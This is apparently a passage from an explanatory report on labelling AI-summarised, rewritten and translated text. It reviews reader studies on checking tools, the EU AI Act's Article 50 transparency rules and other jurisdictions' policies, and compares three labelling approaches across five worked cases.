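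This doesn't quite show that references make people believe false answers. Li and Aral varied the quality of the references, not the accuracy of the answers, and an answer can be correct even if its link is broken. But a reader who learns that a source doesn't exist should become more doubtful, and on average these readers didn't. References significantly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects, including inflation, but not on vaccines or gun control.

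People who saw references spent longer on the answers. They also clicked more, which is unsurprising because the comparison group had no links to click. If most readers find the presence of links reassuring, adding them to a faulty summary may increase over-reliance. Platforms should therefore judge links by whether people use them to find mistakes, not by whether they raise trust.

### Links for summaries

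The tools for checking differ in which errors they can reveal and in who can use them.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Contradicted claims, unsupported claims and omissions | Anyone who can read the sources | It takes time, and few people open them |
| Link for each claim | Contradicted and unsupported claims | Anyone who can read the sources | It doesn't lead to what the summary left out |
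| Switch to the original text | Any error of translation | People who know the original language | Most people who need the translation can't use it |
| Back-translation | Changes of meaning | People who know the original language, such as the author | It can add errors or hide them |
| Quality warning | Text that software rates as doubtful | Anyone | The software misses errors and raises false alarms |

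A list of sources is the most complete tool for checking a summary, because a reader who reads the originals can also find what the summary left out. But she then has to do much of the reading the summary was supposed to save her.

Checking is much faster when each claim has its own link, particularly if the link opens the source at the right passage. Some links in AI Overviews already include a short piece of the cited text for this purpose. A reader who doubted the claim about Artemis II could use such a link to go straight to the sentence about the mission's route.

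This convenience can keep readers from noticing what a summary leaves out. Suppose each sentence of the pool summary links to the matching sentence in the article. Every link would confirm the summary, and the reader would never reach the paragraph about the sponsor. She might end up more confident in the summary than if she hadn't checked. Claim links are therefore best for catching invented details, but readers who need to know about exceptions and conditions still need to read the article.

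### Switching to the original of a translation

X's "Show original" and Facebook's "See original" are the most direct way to check a translation. Someone who reads Dhivehi could use the option to see that Modi's post didn't mention anti-India campaigns. Few other readers could, since even with the original beside the translation, museum visitors who knew some Spanish missed errors that read fluently.

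Even people who don't know the original language well may be able to check names, dates and numbers against the original. A Japanese fan with basic English could have opened the *Fate/Grand Order* announcement and seen that it named a different partner. A visible original also lets bilingual readers warn others.

### Back-translation and quality warnings

Back-translation uses software to translate a translation back into the original language, so that someone who knows only that language can compare the result with the original. Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a correct one for comparison. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested both on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese, in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*.

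The physicians saw 28 sentences from real instructions for patients leaving an emergency department, each with a Chinese version by Google Translate. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The participants first made these decisions without help. Then 35 of them saw back-translations of the same sentences, and 30 saw ratings from quality-estimation software, which classed each translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or missing significant parts.

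Mehandru and colleagues scored each physician by weighting every decision by confidence:

score = average of (± confidence ÷ 5)

The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one, so a physician who is completely sure scores 1 for that sentence if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. If she is right but rates her confidence at only 2, she scores 0.4. The average score, multiplied by 100, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality ratings, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which wasn't a significant change. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone had already seen the sentences, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

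Back-translation was much better at exposing the dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians correctly decided not to give a patient the translation.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the faulty translation | With back-translation | With quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
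| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The ratings help explain the poor results in the last column. The software rated both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning. A physician could reasonably take that to mean they were fine to use, even though the lost part might be the dose. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, only two got the worst rating, and two got the best.

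Back-translation has the opposite weakness. Physicians who used it did worse on adequate translations than those who saw quality ratings. Good Chinese can turn into odd English when it is translated back, and the physician can't tell which step caused the problem. Back-translation may have made the physicians warier of translations in general, much like label A in the invented example. Translating back can also correct an error and so hide it, which may be why most physicians approved the sentence about painkillers.

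False alarms would be more common in a real hospital, because the researchers deliberately picked sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. In earlier research that they cite, about 8% of the sentences that Google translated into Chinese risked significant harm. But a physician who rejects a good translation can usually ask an interpreter, so the extra caution that back-translation encourages is probably worthwhile for medical instructions. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two tools.

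Back-translation may be less useful to people with less at stake. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues in which people used machine translation to book a hotel room. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident in the translation but didn't improve it.

Unlike most readers of translated posts, the physicians also understood the original. An English speaker who doesn't know Kannada gains nothing from seeing an English translation turned back into Kannada. Back-translation is therefore mainly useful to authors, and a platform could show it to them before publishing a translation of their posts. Siddaramaiah's office would probably have learned from it that the English version announced his death.

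Quality warnings are the only tool in the table made for readers who can't understand the original. To be useful, they probably need to be more specific than the ones in this experiment. The physicians said they would most like to be told plainly whether the translation was correct, where the errors were, and what type of errors they were.

Even a specific warning may not lead readers to investigate. In Li and Aral's experiment, the highlighting that lowered trust also led participants to click less and spend less time on the answers. Trust still fell, but by less, when the highlighting marked well-supported statements as well as doubtful ones. Readers may have taken the colours as a judgement of the whole answer.

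Platforms can often check summaries themselves. Xu and colleagues' software found unsupported claims automatically, and human checkers agreed with all 60 of the "ambiguous", "incorrect" and "omitted" labels they reviewed. Google could run a similar check on each Overview and remove the claims that fail, which would spare readers the work. The check would not restore a missing condition like the pool's sponsor, because such software examines only the claims in a summary.

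## Deciding whether transformed content needs a different disclosure from generated content

One reason to label transformed content differently from generated content is that transformed content has an original the label can link to. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, whether a text needs a label depends instead mostly on how much AI changed it, what it is about and whether a person checked it.

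The relevant rules, in Article 50, give separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system for its work, as a newspaper does when it summarises an article with ChatGPT. People who use AI only for personal purposes are not deployers, and neither are platforms that only host other people's content.

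### Hidden marks for summaries and rewrites

Article 50(2) requires providers to make their systems' output recognisable to software, for example with a watermark or metadata, and to offer a way of detecting it. Ordinary readers don't see this marking. The Act requires that people get this information by their "first exposure" to the content, which under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) means the moment when someone chooses to check it with a detection tool. A hidden mark therefore won't make most readers more careful, although it could help a platform decide which texts to label.

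The duty to mark AI output doesn't apply when AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission lists grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that go well beyond minor corrections, even if much of the text is still the author's. When a chatbot does both kinds of work, only the more heavily changed output needs a mark.

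The guidance on rewrites is inconsistent about style. The Commission excludes from standard editing material changes that affect a text's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone would require a mark. But its example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning" together. Stage 2 of the four-stage spectrum covers changes of form, including tone, so some stage 2 rewrites are clearly exempt and others are doubtful. A change of tone can also affect what a writer seems to intend. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI help made writers seem more extreme even when they had supplied a full paragraph.

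Translation is exempt on the assumption that it keeps the meaning of its source. Grok's translation of Modi's greeting to the Maldives drastically changed the meaning. The Commission says that whether an alteration is substantial must be assessed case by case, so a translation this bad might need a mark. That would be hard to apply because the provider doesn't know in advance which translations are wrong.

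### Visible labels for text of public interest

Article 50(4) matters more to readers. It requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. (The same paragraph covers deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video.)

The Commission interprets both "published" and "matters of public interest" broadly. A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle article about diets and disease that was partly altered by AI. A fantasy novel doesn't need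 a label, even if AI wrote all of it.

It's less clear how the rule applies to AI Overviews. The Commission doesn't consider a chatbot's news summary to be published if only the person who asked for it can see it. Google shows an Overview in response to one person's search, but thousands of people may type the same query. If they all get much the same text, Google has arguably published it.

Amazon's review summaries probably fall outside the rule in most cases, because the Commission excludes product descriptions unless they contain claims about matters such as health or consumer safety. But the summary that wrongly described an inversion table as a desk also included praise for its "pain relief", which is a claim about health.

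A deployer doesn't have to label a text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spellcheck, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The responsible party should also make its identity and contact details easy to find.

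Under this exception, a newspaper could publish the summary of the swimming pool article without a label, because an editor compared it with the article. The editor missed the possible sponsor, but the Commission requires at minimum a check for accuracy. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate even if the summary leaves out something important. Readers would know whom to complain to, but they would have no sign that AI had chosen what to include.

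The exception ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. This could affect Google's AI headlines in Discover, because Google's software replaces the publisher's headline with one the publisher's editors haven't approved. If Google showed European readers a rewritten headline about something like the US drone ban, the headline would probably need a label.

The notice in Google's test might not satisfy the rule, because Discover readers saw it only after tapping "See more". A disclosure must be clear and easy to distinguish from its surroundings, and readers must be able to perceive it without any special action. The Commission gives notices buried under layers of menus as an example of what doesn't count.

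### Conflicting guidance on translation

Article 50(4) has no exception for editing or translation like the one in Article 50(2), so its treatment of translation is especially unclear. The Commission lists an AI translation of a human-written article as text that qualifies for the human-review exception if a person has reviewed the translation. The translation would need that exception only if it otherwise required a label. This suggests that an unreviewed translation of a news article needs a visible label, even though it needs no hidden mark.

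The opposite interpretation is also possible. Few people would say that a faithful translation "manipulates" a text, and elsewhere the Commission treats translation as a minor alteration. The example may only mean that review removes any doubt.

If unreviewed translations do need a label, social networks will find the exception for reviewed text hard to use. A reviewer must have relevant knowledge, which presumably includes both languages. In the museum experiment, only visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed the fluent errors. No platform could have a bilingual person check every translated post, so platforms would have to label translated posts on public affairs, and it would be simpler to label all translated posts.

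### The rules in force in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, gave providers extra time to add hidden marks if their systems were on the market before that date. This extension, which Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) describe as a limited postponement, ended on 2 December. It did not cover visible labels, which deployers have had to use since August.

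Deployers don't need to label text published before 2 August, but they must label text that AI wrote before that date if they publish it afterwards. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the text in July but said the guidelines would apply only after it had formally adopted them in all languages. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

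The European Commission also published a code of practice in June, drafted by independent experts. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code requires deployers to use an EU icon or an equivalent label.

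The icons come close to distinguishing transformed from generated content, but they don't quite manage it. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes three:

- a basic icon, for any AI involvement, which a publisher can combine with its own wording
- "Fully AI-Generated", for content with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from the prompt
- "Partially AI-Modified", for human-made content that someone has partly changed with AI

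The Commission gives AI news summaries as an example of "Fully AI-Generated". This is accurate in that the model writes every sentence, but readers who see the icon above a reporter's article may conclude that AI wrote the article too. "Partially AI-Modified" would also mislead, by suggesting that some of the reporter's sentences remain. Neither icon indicates that there is an original to check.

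The basic icon is more promising. In the Commission's user tests, it performed better on every measure when it appeared with a word such as "modified". A newspaper could put "Summary of our reporter's article by" in front of the icon. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has kept to two categories, "AI CREATED" and "AI MODIFIED", in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*.

### Other countries and platform policies

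China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden metadata. The duty to add a visible label covers several kinds of service listed in China's earlier rules on synthetic content, including software that imitates a person in generating or editing text. Chinese law therefore covers some editing, whereas the EU exempts the lightest editing. However, the earlier rules concern services that might confuse or mislead the public, so it's doubtful whether a corrected comma or a routine translation needs a visible label.

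China also gives platforms a larger role, requiring them to look for hidden marks and tell readers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. People who publish AI content must declare it.

India's rules of February 2026 more explicitly exempt good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the meaning, and the use of software only for purposes such as translation or accessibility. But they apply only to audio and visual material, so they don't help classify a rewritten post. California's AI Transparency Act also leaves out text.

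Platforms' policies focus on images and video too. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and later moved the label into a menu if AI had edited the image but not generated it. YouTube's disclosure policy, introduced the same year, covers realistic content that creators have generated or meaningfully altered. It doesn't require disclosure for minor edits or for scripts written with AI.

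*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, September 2026) examined how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content in practice. It covers 10,722 image and video posts, 500 of which experts classified by hand. The test uploads mentioned earlier come from the same study. All four platforms now apply labels automatically, but only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified had a platform label. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

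Rijsbosch and colleagues assessed the platforms mainly against the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections. Article 35(1)(k) suggests prominent markings for realistic fake images, audio and video, but does not mention text. The researchers decided what platforms should label by using the distinction in the Commission's AI Act guidelines between standard edits and changes of meaning.

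The study can't show how often platforms label summaries or translations, but it found that platforms often removed the standard signals of AI origin from uploaded files. If platforms treat marks on text the same way, the hidden marks that Article 50(2) requires will do little to help them label rewritten posts. Copying text into a post can also remove metadata before the platform receives it.

### One label for all AI involvement

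One possible policy would put the same label on every text that AI wrote or changed. Nobody would have to decide whether a rewrite had altered the style or the meaning. The EU's rules are most confusing on this point. Publishers also couldn't choose the most flattering term, such as "AI-influenced" instead of "AI-generated".

People outside the organisation that made a text usually can't tell how AI contributed to it. Even for images and videos, Rijsbosch and colleagues put advanced generation and manipulation techniques in one category, partly because annotators increasingly can't tell them apart. They also cite research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which users wanted labels on all AI content on social media.

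A single label for transformed and generated content would soon be almost everywhere, since much professional writing would need it if grammar correction counts. Readers would see the same words above a post that AI corrected and one that it invented. Because people tend to assume that AI wrote all of a labelled post, they would probably trust the corrected one too little.

A universal label would also be hard to enforce, because it would depend on authors to disclose rewrites that platforms can't detect.

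### Little or no disclosure for transformed text

Others argue that transformed text needs less disclosure than generated text because it has a human source. An author who has AI polish her post still decides what to say and is responsible for every sentence. Newspapers don't usually disclose that a copy editor rewrote a paragraph. The EU's exemption for standard editing reflects similar reasoning.

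Altay and Gilardi found that readers have little doubt about headlines AI has only polished, which gives this view some support. But their participants favoured labels for most lesser uses of AI, so readers may value disclosure for reasons other than accuracy.

A human source justifies less disclosure only if that person has approved the result. Siddaramaiah was no more responsible for Meta's false announcement of his death than if a stranger had made it up. The mistake was more harmful because it appeared under his name as an official message. When a platform changes someone's words without asking, the human source is therefore a reason for more disclosure.

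Authors who request a rewrite may also fail to check it. Readers of the LinkedIn posts didn't penalise an idea the model had invented, and the author might not notice it. That idea has no human source, although the rest of the post does.

### A label that names the operation and links the original

A third policy is to give transformed content its own label, describing what AI did and linking to the source. A translated post might be labeled "AI translated this from Kannada", next to a link to the original. Generated text would be labeled as written by AI from a short instruction, so readers would know to look elsewhere for confirmation.

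A separate label for transformed content addresses the risk that the text misrepresents a particular person or article. A reader who sees "AI summary of our reporter's article" knows whose work is being summarized and where to check if something seems wrong.

Saying what AI did to the content also corrects the assumption that it did everything, which may be why disclosing an AI-assisted translation did so little harm to trust in the Trusting News experiment.

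That result concerns trust, and nobody seems to have tested whether naming the operation helps readers notice a bad summary or translation. The evidence on links is discouraging because few readers open them, and their presence alone can increase trust.

Some originals are also private, deleted or behind a paywall. An author who uses AI to rewrite an angry draft, for example, may have good reason not to publish the draft. In these cases, a label can still identify the text as an AI rewrite, summary or translation, but it can't reasonably link to the original.

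A label can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose someone has a chatbot write a post from a one-line instruction and X then translates it. "Translated by AI" is true, but it suggests that a person chose the original words. X knows only about the translation, so the label should describe only the translation.

### Five cases under the law and the three policies

Suppose that the director of a swimming charity writes a public post, as part of her job, about the council's plan to close the pool. Council decisions are a matter of public interest, so Article 50(4) could apply. The cases are:

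1. She has AI correct her grammar.
2. She has AI make an angry draft sound polite.
3. She has AI improve the post, and it adds that 4,000 people use the pool every week. She doesn't know whether this is true.
4. A newspaper puts an AI summary above its reporter's article about the plan.
5. A social network automatically translates her post for readers abroad.

| Case | EU: hidden mark | EU: visible label |
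|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | No | Almost certainly not |
| Tone rewrite | Unclear | Unclear if nobody reviews it |
| Rewrite that adds a claim | Yes | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| News summary | Yes | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| Translated post | No, if it is faithful | Unclear if nobody reviews it |

The exception applies when a person has reviewed the text or it has been under editorial control, and someone has editorial responsibility for it. It would also remove the need for a visible label on the tone rewrite and the translation, but it does not affect hidden marks.

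The grammar fix probably doesn't need a disclosure. Article 50(4) has no exception for editing, but the Commission says that only a substantive AI change cancels an earlier review, and it would be odd to treat a corrected comma as manipulation. The tone rewrite is harder to judge. It keeps all the director's claims, but her anger may be part of what she meant to communicate, and a polite version could make her seem less opposed to the closure.

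In the third case, the director could avoid the visible label if she reviewed the post properly and the charity took responsibility for it. She would have to find out whether 4,000 people really use the pool, not just read the post and like it. That check would largely solve the problem even without a label, because a person would then be vouching for the claim.

The three policies lead to different labels:

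| Case | One label for all | Little or no disclosure | Operation and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | "AI used" | None | None, or "AI corrected the grammar" |
| Tone rewrite | "AI used" | None | "AI rewrote the author's draft" |
| Rewrite that adds a claim | "AI used" | A label, unless the author checks the claim | "AI added information to the author's draft" |
| News summary | "AI used" | None if an editor checked it, otherwise "AI summary" | "AI summary of our reporter's article", with a link |
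| Translated post | "AI used" | None, or "Translated" | "AI translated this from English", with a link |

No single policy is best for all five cases. A label on the grammar fix would make some readers doubt an accurate post and give them almost no useful information. The same is probably true of the tone rewrite if the director has read and agrees with it, though she may not notice how it changes readers' impression of her. In the third case, a label is a poor substitute for checking the figure, because a reader who learns that AI added something still doesn't know whether it is true or which sentence to doubt.

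A label that names the operation is clearly better than either alternative for the summary and the translation. The original is public, so the newspaper and the social network can easily link to it.

The case for labelling the translation is stronger than the case for labelling the summary, although EU law is less clear about the translation. The newspaper's editor can check the summary against the article and correct it before publication. The director may never see the translation of her post, and many of its readers can't compare it with what she wrote. X already names the original language and offers a "Show original" option. Saying that AI made the translation would add only a few words, and would give readers a reason to consider whether the software was at fault before blaming her for a strange or offensive sentence.
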